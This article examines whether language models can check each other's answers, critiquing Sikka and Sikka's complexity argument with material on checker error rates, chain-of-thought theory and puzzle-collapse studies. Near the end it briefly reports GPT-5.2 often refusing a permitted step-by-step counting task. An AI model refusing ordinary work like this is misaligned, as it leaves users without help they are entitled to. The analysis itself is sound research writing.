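# Can AI systems reliably check each other's answers to problems too hard for them?

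## What does it mean for one AI system to check another?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and people now use such models to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Many of the answers are right. The wrong ones tend to read just as fluently, so a user who could not have solved the problem often has no way to sort them. One common remedy is to hand the answer to another language model, or to the same one a second time, and ask whether it is correct. That helps only if the checking system can tell right from wrong on the problem in question, and Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued in a 2025 paper that above a certain level of computational complexity no language-model agent can. (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to other software, so that it can carry out a task over many steps.)

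A solver produces an answer, and a checker receives the problem and the answer and returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used fifteen models in both roles, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The checkers wrote out some reasoning and then a one-word verdict without seeing an answer key, which the researchers used afterwards to mark the verdicts. People want checkers because there is usually no answer key outside a laboratory. But the verdict is generated text, like the answer, and can be wrong in the same ways.

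In self-checking, a model judges its own answer. In checking by a second model, a different model judges it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) divides this second case by whether the two models belong to the same family, such as a large and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, or to different ones. In mutual checking, language-model agents judge each other's answers, and no outside authority makes the final decision. With an external checker, the verdict comes from something other than a language model, such as a program that runs code against tests, a laboratory measurement, or a proof assistant like Lean, which accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from fixed rules.

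Real projects mix these kinds of checking. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science. Lean, an external checker, verified the formal proof. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that other instances of the same models reviewed that proof, and that AI models, not a mechanical procedure, compared it with the printed version. The match between the two versions therefore rested on self-checking.

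### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a rare one. The program turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length *d* is several thousand in large models, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention compares each token's vector with those of earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and mixes in information from them according to those weights. This lets a pronoun's vector carry information about the noun it stands for. Another step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This fixed sequence of operations, called a forward pass, produces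 one token. The program adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

The amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. In a text of *n* tokens, attention compares about *n*²/2 pairs, and each comparison takes about *d* multiplications, so this part of the work grows as *n*²*d*. Before producing its first token, a model does as much work on a sum a child could do as on a question of the same length that would take a supercomputer a year.

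Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, loosens this limit. Each token of this text adds another forward pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced, much as a person multiplying long numbers uses the partial products on the page. The total computation therefore grows with the length of the text, up to a maximum the operator sets. Lu and colleagues, for instance, stopped their solvers and checkers at 8,192 tokens.

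Tool use lets a language model have other software do part of the computation. The model writes a command, such as a short program, and the surrounding software runs it and inserts the result into the text. The program isn't subject to the limits on the forward pass and can run for as long as the operator allows. The model is still the checker if it issues the verdict, though the verdict may rest on a calculation the model didn't perform.

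### How computer scientists measure difficulty

How many seconds an algorithm takes depends on the machine, so computer scientists count elementary steps and ask how the count grows with the size of the input, *n*. An algorithm takes O(*n*²) steps, read "order *n* squared", if there is some constant *c* such that it never needs more than *c* times *n*² steps once *n* is large enough. Doubling the input then quadruples this limit. If the number of steps grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ, adding just one unit to the input doubles it. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

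An algorithm can take far more steps than the problem it solves requires. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two tables of numbers (matrices), each with *n* rows and *n* columns, works out each of the *n*² entries of the product separately, using *n* multiplications for each. This takes about *n*³ steps, but the problem doesn't require that many. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs only about *n*^2.81, and that decades of refinement brought the exponent down to about 2.371 by 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 9/4. These figures are all upper bounds on the exponent. Proving that no method can do better requires a proof about every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI produced one on 24 November 2026, with the same exponent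 of 9/4.

We can even know how much computation a problem requires without having an algorithm that achieves it. OpenAI's October proof established the bound without constructing such an algorithm, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit one.

Complexity classes group problems by the resources they need. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, offers the example of an employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Yet if someone hands over a list of 300 names, confirming it takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Four classes matter here:

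- P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can settle in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.
- NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra evidence such as the list of names, that an algorithm can confirm in polynomial time. "Does this network contain a group of mutual friends of such-and-such a size?" is in NP.
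- coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this network free of any such group?" is in coNP: one list of names refutes it, but nobody knows a short proof that would confirm it for every network.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes the other three.

Whether P and NP differ is still an open problem. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the probability that they differ at 96 percent.

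These classes describe how difficulty grows in the worst case, so they can mislead about a particular case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions, takes exponential time. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. More often, problems turn out to be easier in practice than their class suggests. Satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing software often solves real instances of such problems, or comes close.

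### What an acceptance is worth

A checker can go wrong in two ways. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. To know how far to trust an accepted answer, a user needs the precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision can't be calculated from the two error rates alone, because it also depends on how often the solver is right.

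Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a solver gets 20 percent of a set of hard problems right. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The checker accepts 180 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones, so only 43 percent of the 420 answers it accepts are right. If the solver were right 80 percent of the time, 92 percent of the answers the same checker accepted would be right.

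| Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 problems | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| 20% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| 80% | 720 | 60 | 92% |

The checker is equally good in every row. It accepts right answers at three times the rate of wrong ones, so an acceptance triples the odds that the answer is right. Odds of one to four become three to four, while odds of four to one become twelve to one. With a checker of fixed quality, an acceptance is therefore least reliable when the solver is weakest, which is when people most want a check. The false acceptance rate would have to fall from 30 percent to 2.5 percent to bring precision up to 90 percent for the 20 percent solver.

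The checker still helps on hard problems. Lu and colleagues measure its usefulness by "verifier gain", the precision minus the solver's own accuracy. The gain is 23 percentage points for the 20 percent solver and only 12 for the 80 percent solver. Even with that gain, the 20 percent solver's filtered answers are wrong more often than right. For a solver that is right once in a hundred attempts, the gain shrinks to about two points.

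The rates in the example are realistic for some checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research synthesis on unreliable checkers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A stricter model it cites, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. If that model checked the solver that is right 20 percent of the time, it would reject about two in five right answers, and about 88 percent of the answers it accepted would be correct. However, the test used artificially corrupted answers as the wrong ones, and a solver's own mistakes may be harder to spot. In a small trial on scheduling delivery drones, *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a checker that accepted one of 34 invalid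 mathematical formulations and rejected four of 39 valid ones. That is a good result, but accepting one more invalid formulation would have doubled the false acceptance rate.

Real checkers' error rates also vary with the problem and the solver. Zhou and colleagues found that their checkers recognised fewer of the correct answers as problems got harder, and missed more of the errors when a stronger solver had made them. Error rates measured on one benchmark with one solver may therefore not hold for others.

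Theorists require more of a checking procedure than good average performance. A procedure is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so with at most a small stated probability. It is complete if every correct answer can be presented in a form it accepts. Soundness must hold for each wrong answer separately, including one designed to be accepted. A checker with a false acceptance rate of 1 percent on a benchmark may still be unsound, because it may accept particular wrong answers every time.

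### Three questions to keep apart

People discussing AI checking often confuse three questions, which are whether a check is possible in principle, whether present models carry it out, and whether two models fail on the same cases. Whether a check is possible depends on the problem, the evidence that comes with the answer and the computation available to the checker, and mathematics can sometimes settle the question. In the Facebook example the check is possible, since 44,850 look-ups are enough.

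A language model with the list of names and the friendship records may still skip some pairs, misread others, or report that all of them match without having checked them. No theorem about the problem rules out these failures. Experiments are needed to measure how often they happen, and the rate can change with the next model.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make or miss together more often than chance would give, and they can make a second checker less useful. Suppose the user of the 20 percent solver adds a second checker with the same error rates as the first and keeps only the answers that both accept. If the two err independently, 81 percent of right answers and 9 percent of wrong ones get through, and precision rises from 43 to 69 percent. If they err on exactly the same answers, the second checker accepts the same answers as the first, and precision stays at 43 percent.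 Each checker tested alone would score the same in both cases, so detecting the correlation requires testing them on the same answers and comparing their mistakes.

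## What is the argument that two agents cannot check each other?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) use the fixed amount of arithmetic in a forward pass to derive a limit on the tasks a language model can carry out, and then a limit on the answers it can check. Below, *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *d* is the length of each token's vector, and *n* is the size of the problem the prompt describes.

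### A fixed number of operations

The first premise is that attention takes O(*N*²·*d*) operations. Sikka and Sikka give the fuller count as O(*N*²·*d* + *N*·*d*²), but drop the second term because prompts can be much longer than *d*, reaching a million tokens in some models. They then use *N*²·*d* as the operation count for the whole model.

The second premise is that this amount of computation depends on the prompt's length, not its content. Sikka and Sikka counted operations on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. One prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and another posed a quadratic equation in words. Both were 17 tokens long, and Sikka and Sikka report the same total for any prompt of that length, 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as addition and multiplication).

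For the same prompt, the formula *N*²·*d* gives a far smaller number, about 890,000, where *d* = 3,072 is the vector length in this model. The measured number is larger because the model uses each of its roughly 3.2 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, for about one multiplication and one addition per token. Over 17 tokens that makes 109 billion operations, and attention's share is tiny. The measurement therefore supports the premise that wording doesn't affect the number of operations, but at this prompt length it can't show whether that number grows as *N*².

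### Tasks that need more

A task that needs a certain number of steps can't be completed correctly in fewer. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model can't correctly carry out any task whose complexity exceeds O(*N*²·*d*), the amount of computation in one forward pass over the prompt. They give three examples of tasks that exceed this limit.

The first task is to list every string of *k* tokens from a set of *n* tokens. There are *n*^*k* of them, so even with two tokens and strings of length 50, the list has about 10¹⁵ entries, although the request fits on one line. The model will still produce a reply, because each forward pass yields a likely next token, but they argue that picking likely tokens is not the same as computing the list. They make the same claim about a model that only has to give the number of such strings, though that number is *n*^*k*, which takes a few multiplications to compute.

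The second example is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the schoolbook method, which takes roughly *n*³ steps. Sikka and Sikka write that a model can't do this correctly once *n* exceeds the size of its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that means about 10¹⁵ multiplications. Other methods of multiplying matrices need fewer steps. They also name the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network in time proportional to the cube of the number of points, along with some database operations and simulations of fluid flow.

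Sikka and Sikka's third example is agents. Any task a user can give a language model can also be given to an agent, so they apply the same limit to agents that make payments, file taxes or manage industrial equipment. Such an agent's mistakes are actions rather than just wrong sentences, so it is natural to have a second agent check its work.

### The second agent

Sikka and Sikka argue that the second agent can't do this in general, because checking a solution is often harder than producing one. Their main example is the travelling salesperson problem. Given *n* cities and the distance between each pair, the solver proposes a route that visits every city and returns to the start. It is easy to add up the length of that route but hard to confirm that no other route is shorter, just as it is hard to rule out every group of 300 friends in the Facebook example.

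A checker that compares the proposed route with every alternative must consider (*n* − 1)!/2 routes for *n* cities. Once the starting city is fixed, the others can be visited in (*n* − 1)! orders, but half of these are the same routes in reverse. For 20 cities this gives about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which Sikka and Sikka round to 10¹⁷. Adding a twenty-first city multiplies the number by 20.

This far exceeds the computation in a forward pass. Suppose a prompt uses 1,000 tokens to list the 190 distances between 20 cities. Llama-3.2-3B performs about 6.4 billion operations per token, so one pass over the prompt takes over 6 trillion. That is about one operation for every 10,000 routes, and calculating the length of a single route takes about twenty additions. The calculation depends on Sikka and Sikka's condition that the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, though practical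 software relies on such shortcuts.

Sikka and Sikka extend the point to delivery routing, packing goods into containers, scheduling airline crews and model checking, which tests software or hardware by exploring every state the system can reach. A system with 40 independent on-off settings has about a trillion states, and each further setting doubles the number. They consider model checking especially relevant because writing and checking software is one of the most common uses of language models.

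The general argument concerns two agents, which they call *A*₁ and *A*₂. Here *A*₁ is the solver and *A*₂ the checker:

1. *A*₁ receives a problem *P* whose cost grows as *n*³ or faster.
2. *A*₂ has to decide whether *A*₁'s solution is correct.
3. Nothing that *A*₂ does can cost more than O(*N*²·*d*).
4. A procedure that reliably checks solutions to *P* will in general also cost at least *n*³.
5. Therefore *A*₂ can't, in general, accurately verify *A*₁'s solution.

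The fourth step extends the limit on solving problems to checking answers. Sikka and Sikka support this step with examples but don't prove it, and it fails for some problems, such as the list of 300 names.

If the steps hold, *A*₂ must do the same check with the same number of operations whether *A*₁ is a copy of *A*₂, a model from another company or a human expert. The argument therefore covers self-checking, checking by a second model and mutual checking. Better training wouldn't help, because it changes the values of a model's parameters, not how much arithmetic the model does with them. The argument assumes that *A*₂ works without tools, since the third step doesn't apply to a program that *A*₂ runs.

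### The theorem, its proof and the corollary

Sikka and Sikka state in Theorem 1, their main result, that a language model, or an agent that relies on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*. If the prompt is only slightly longer than *n*, then *N*²·*d* is close to *n*²·*d*, which *n*³ exceeds once *n* is larger than *d*. Leaving constant factors aside, the threshold is a problem size of several thousand.

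Sikka and Sikka open their paper with the usual definition of hallucination, which is output that is false or nonsensical. In their discussion, they also count responses that happen to be right if the model didn't carry out the task correctly. For example, a checker that accepted everything would give the right verdict on every correct answer, but those verdicts would still be hallucinations in this broader sense. So the theorem doesn't predict how often a checker will be wrong.

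The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, algorithms can solve more problems when they have more time. If one time limit, *t*₂(*n*), grows sufficiently faster than another, *t*₁(*n*), then some yes-or-no problems can be solved within *t*₂ but not within *t*₁.

One can prove this by constructing such a problem. Each input is the description of an algorithm, and the correct answer is the opposite of what that algorithm outputs within time *t*₁ when given its own description. Any algorithm that finishes within *t*₁ therefore gives the wrong answer when the input is its own description. An algorithm with the longer limit *t*₂ can answer every input correctly, because it has time to run the described algorithm and reverse the result.

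Sikka and Sikka substitute *N*²·*d* for *t*₁. They conclude that infinitely many tasks need more time than a language model has, and that models will fail to carry out these tasks correctly. The hierarchy theorem guarantees that such tasks exist, but it doesn't establish that matrix multiplication or the travelling salesperson problem is one of them.

The corollary applies this to checking. Sikka and Sikka reason that verification is itself a computation, and that many verification tasks take more than *N*²·*d* operations. They conclude that agents can be given some tasks whose results no language model can correctly check. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that models can't verify the accuracy of tasks at all beyond a certain complexity. Someone could accept the corollary and still think that most hard problems have answers a model can check. The stronger claim requires the fourth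 step of the two-agent argument to hold for every task above the threshold.

They also describe a more direct way to exceed the limit. A user could instruct a model to perform any task that requires more floating-point operations than the model performs in responding to a prompt of that length. They suggest that this threshold is, in a sense, a bound on the model's intelligence.

Sikka and Sikka's argument is entirely deductive. They measured operation counts but ran no experiment in which one agent checks another's work, so they have no error rates to compare with their conclusion.

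### Groups of models and reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka limit their claim to individual models and write that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". They cite Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* and Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which treat intelligence as something that can emerge from unintelligent parts. Sikka and Sikka don't explain how this fits with the argument about *A*₁ and *A*₂. The two may be compatible because a group of agents could divide a long check into pieces that each member can manage, whereas *A*₂ has to do the whole check alone. But the paper doesn't estimate how large such a group would have to be or explain how its members would catch one another's mistakes.

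They are less willing to make an exception for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They doubt that these models overcome the limits ("intuitively we don't believe they do"), but leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They give two reasons. First, each forward pass has the same limit as before, and a single step of the reasoning may need more computation than one pass provides. Second, a model is allowed to write far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would require.

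They cite experiments at Apple in which Shojaee, Bengio and colleagues found that the performance of reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of some puzzles. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. At five tokens per move, the full twenty-disk solution would take over 5 million tokens. The example fits the second reason better than the first. It also shows that the second reason depends on the size of the token budget, since a model that can write more tokens can do more computation.

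### Reception

Sikka and Sikka posted the paper in July 2025, with a note that they would submit it to AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026. It is unclear whether the conference accepted it. Papernotes' *Hallucination Detection*, a third-party page of paper summaries, lists it under AAAI 2026. But the same page includes a study of reliability scores that also appears in *Posters*, the programme of an AAAI workshop, so the listing doesn't show that the paper was in the main conference.

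The paper received little attention until WIRED wrote about it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP who studied under the AI pioneer John McCarthy, wrote the paper with his son Varin. In *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, an article for Futurism, Landymore describes the paper as not peer reviewed and recounts what Sikka told WIRED about AI agents. "There is no way they can be reliable," Sikka said, and he agreed that people should forget about having them run nuclear power plants.

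Landymore's headline goes well beyond the theorem. Plenty of functional work, such as booking a hotel room, requires far fewer steps than the cube of a large *n*. Vishal Sikka was also more moderate than the headline, telling WIRED that the limitation applies to "a pure LLM" and that developers can build components around a model to overcome it. The paper also mentions systems that combine language models with more rigorous methods. Its examples include AlphaGeometry2, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program for geometric deduction, and Vianai Systems, which Vishal Sikka founded and runs, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy.

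He also thinks language models can be useful for complex work. In February 2026, he said that one person using AI coding tools had taken two weeks to recreate a large online service that 15 engineers had built over nine months (Padmanabhan, 2026, *AI super-users seeing productivity gains*).

Landymore also compares the paper with work OpenAI researchers published in September 2025. They accepted that models would never be accurate all the time, but denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A checker could likewise report that it can't tell whether an answer is correct. This wouldn't verify the answer, but it would avoid giving the user false assurance.

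ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, denied that the paper's conclusions apply to its products. According to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*, the company's Amit Zavery argued that its agents rely less on a language model than the ones Sikka and Sikka examined. ServiceNow attributes their performance largely to 20 years of operating experience and records of 80 billion workflows. The company has an interest in defending its agents, and experience with past workflows doesn't by itself show that the agents can check a hard computation. But the defence is compatible with what Vishal Sikka told WIRED, since it attributes the agents' reliability mainly to what surrounds the language model.

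## Does the argument hold?

The argument holds for a single forward pass on a large enough task. Sikka and Sikka are right that one pass performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and that some tasks need more. But several of their examples need less than one pass provides, and an agent can use many passes, or run a program, before it gives a verdict.

### The data have to fit in the prompt

Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of *N* tokens containing a task of size *n* that takes *n*³ steps. For matrix multiplication, the prompt must include the matrices. Two *n* × *n* matrices have 2*n*² entries, and each entry takes at least one token, so *N* is at least 2*n*² and *n* is at most (*N*/2)^0.5. The *n*³ multiplications of the schoolbook method therefore number at most (*N*/2)^1.5, which grows more slowly than *N*², even without the factor *d*.

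| Rows in each matrix (*n*) | Shortest prompt (*N*) | Multiplications (*n*³) | *N*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 700 | 980,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 100,000 | 20 billion | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²⁰ |

The model's surplus of computation grows with the size of the matrices, because *N*² is at least 4*n* times *n*³. Sikka and Sikka expect failure once *n* exceeds the size of the vocabulary, at around 100,000. But by their formula, a model would have more computation to spare at *n* = 100,000 than at *n* = 100. The prompt would have to be 20 billion tokens long, which is more than any model can take.

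The model can also spread computing the product over many passes. The answer has *n*² entries, so writing it takes at least *n*² tokens, with one pass per token, and each entry needs only *n* multiplications. With 100 rows, each entry needs 100 multiplications, while Llama-3.2-3B performs about 6.4 billion operations per token.

More generally, if *n* is smaller than both *N* and *d*, then *n*³ is smaller than *N*²·*d*. The theorem requires only that *n* be smaller than *N*, so it covers many tasks that fit within the limit. A cubic task exceeds the limit only if *n* is larger than *d* and the prompt is short. With *d* = 3,072 and *n* = 10,000, the prompt would have to be under about 18,000 tokens. Even the sparsest connected network of 10,000 points has 9,999 links, and listing them at two tokens each takes almost 20,000 tokens. Running the Floyd–Warshall algorithm on any connected network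 of that size therefore stays within the limit.

### The cost of one algorithm

Sikka and Sikka base their proof on the time-hierarchy theorem, which compares two time limits that both depend on the length of the whole input. But they express one limit in *N* and the other in *n*. For matrices, the limit that is supposed to be larger is actually smaller.

The hierarchy theorem also doesn't show that any everyday task is hard. Neither does "O(*n*³)", which is only an upper limit, so adding two numbers also takes O(*n*³) steps. For matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka give the number of steps the schoolbook method takes. Strassen's 1969 method needs only about *n*^2.81 steps, or roughly *N*^1.4 for a prompt of length *N*.

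The same problem affects the travelling salesperson example. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method for finding the shortest route, so a route through 20 cities can be checked without comparing it with all of the about 6 × 10¹⁶ alternatives. For each subset of cities and each possible last stop, the method stores the length of the shortest path through that subset, and it builds the results for larger subsets from those for smaller ones. This takes about *n*²·2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the 6 trillion operations in one pass over the prompt. The method uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, so it meets the conditions Sikka and Sikka set.

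Even when a problem needs more time than an algorithm has, the hierarchy theorem implies only that the algorithm gets some inputs wrong. It could be right on almost all the others, so the theorem doesn't show that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" on any particular prompt.

### What written steps add

Counting operations also doesn't measure how few steps a forward pass can perform in sequence, which is its main weakness. Much of the arithmetic within a layer happens in parallel, and the number of layers is fixed.

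Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn one or more bits into one. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no questions that circuits can answer under three restrictions. As the input gets longer, the longest path through the gates must stay within a fixed length, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially. Each gate must compute AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

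Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from attention layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit, using MAJORITY gates for the averaging that attention does. The number of layers is fixed, so the combined circuit has a fixed depth. The proofs assume that the model stores numbers to about log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is now the length of the input.

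TC⁰ lies inside P, and theorists generally believe it is much smaller, but nobody has proved that the two differ. If the usual conjectures are right, no transformer can decide in one pass, for every network, whether a path connects two given points. An ordinary program can do this in time proportional to the size of the network. Matrix multiplication is in TC⁰, because a circuit can compute all the products at once and then add them. Judging difficulty by operation count therefore wrongly makes matrix multiplication the harder of the two tasks.

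Chain of thought removes the restriction on sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any algorithm by reading and writing one symbol at a time on a tape. In the proof, each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer uses attention to add up the recorded moves, find the last time the machine was at that position, and retrieve what it wrote there.

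A chain whose length grows only as log *n* adds little or nothing. One proportional to *n* lets the model carry out procedures that need a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in the complexity class P. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for a slightly idealised transformer, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite later work showing that transformers with ordinary attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

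These results contradict the third step of the two-agent argument, that nothing *A*₂ does can take more than *N*²·*d* operations. A checker that writes *T* tokens before its verdict performs on the order of (*N* + *T*)²·*d* operations in attention alone. The results also answer one of Sikka and Sikka's reasons for doubting reasoning models, that a single reasoning step may need more computation than one pass provides. Any algorithm can be broken into steps small enough for one pass. Sikka and Sikka's other reason, the limited token budget, still stands. Merrill and Sabharwal expect a polynomial number of passes through a large model to require too much computation in practice. Their theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will produce them.

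### How long the chain must be

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention step looks up exactly one token. The simplest task it covers is parity, or deciding whether a string of *N* zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. A chain that always gives the right answer must have a length at least proportional to *N*.

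The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the model attends mostly to those bits. If the chain were much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits would determine every token in it, including the answer, while most of the input could still vary. Flipping any one of the remaining bits would then change the parity but not the model's answer, so the model would be wrong on one of the two inputs.

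Amiri and colleagues proved the same linear minimum for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle digit of a product. Finding a path through a network takes slightly more than one token per link. Chains close to these lengths are also enough. For example, multiplying two *N*-digit numbers can be done in about *N* log *N* tokens, whereas the schoolbook method takes about *N*². No one yet knows whether ordinary attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could learn.

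Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, derived linear minimums for reasoning length from a different simplification, which limits how much information one part of the text can send to the rest in a single pass. They then tested GPT-5.2 on three tasks, with 500 examples at each of six sizes. One task was to decide whether a string has more ones than zeros. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell to the level of guessing as the inputs grew, but with it on, the model was almost always right and used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to the input size. When the model had to reason in its visible answer instead, limits of 50 or 100 words hurt accuracy on larger inputs.

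A checker that must reply with one word and no reasoning can fail at a task a short program does instantly. A token limit that works for small problems may also be too low for larger ones of the same kind.

Tomlinson and colleagues also use the time-hierarchy theorem to derive lower bounds on chain length. Suppose every algorithm for a problem needs at least *t*(*n*) steps, and a forward pass takes about *n*² steps. Any chain that solves the problem must then have at least about *t*(*n*)/*n*² tokens, because otherwise running the model would be a faster algorithm. It follows that for any chosen power of *n*, some problems need chains at least that long. NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP, have no polynomial-length chains unless P = NP. But for specific problems in P, strong enough proven lower bounds on running time are, in their words, "virtually nonexistent".

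### What remains of the limit

A defensible version of Theorem 1 would apply to a checker that runs no code and has a fixed token budget. Such a checker can't give the right verdict on every input if every procedure for the check needs more operations than the model performs in reading the prompt and using up its budget.

Exponential growth makes this a serious limit. A checker that can perform 10¹⁵ operations before giving its verdict can use the Held–Karp method on up to 39 cities, and ten times as many operations would extend that only to 42. Other methods may do better on particular maps, but unless P = NP, none can find the shortest route on every map in polynomial time. So Sikka and Sikka are right that larger budgets won't make every check possible, but the limit is much higher than *N*²·*d*, and for most practical tasks nobody knows exactly where it is.

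A model can also give a wrong answer while staying within the limit, if it uses its operations for the wrong procedure. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count ones step by step, it had enough tokens to do the count but often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The Apple study that Sikka and Sikka cite is better evidence of this second kind of failure than of a computational threshold. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and checked every move with a simulator. They ran 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the Towers of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the models approached this point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the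 solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens at ten tokens per move, and working out each move takes very little computation. The models were therefore failing well within their token limits.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the study's puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, but the study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also calculated that 64,000 tokens are enough to list every move in Tower of Hanoi only up to 12 or 13 disks, and noted that models sometimes cut their lists short on purpose. When asked to write a program instead, several models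 solved the 15-disk puzzle in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because, as Lawsen acknowledges, accuracy collapsed long before the token limit. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

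Small errors that add up could explain much of the collapse. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) calculate in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that a model that gets 99.99 percent of its moves right would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2 percent of attempts. If its errors were independent, it got about 99.3 percent of its moves right. At that rate it would solve seven disks 43 percent of the time and nine disks 3 percent of the time. That drop would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model was equally reliable on every move.

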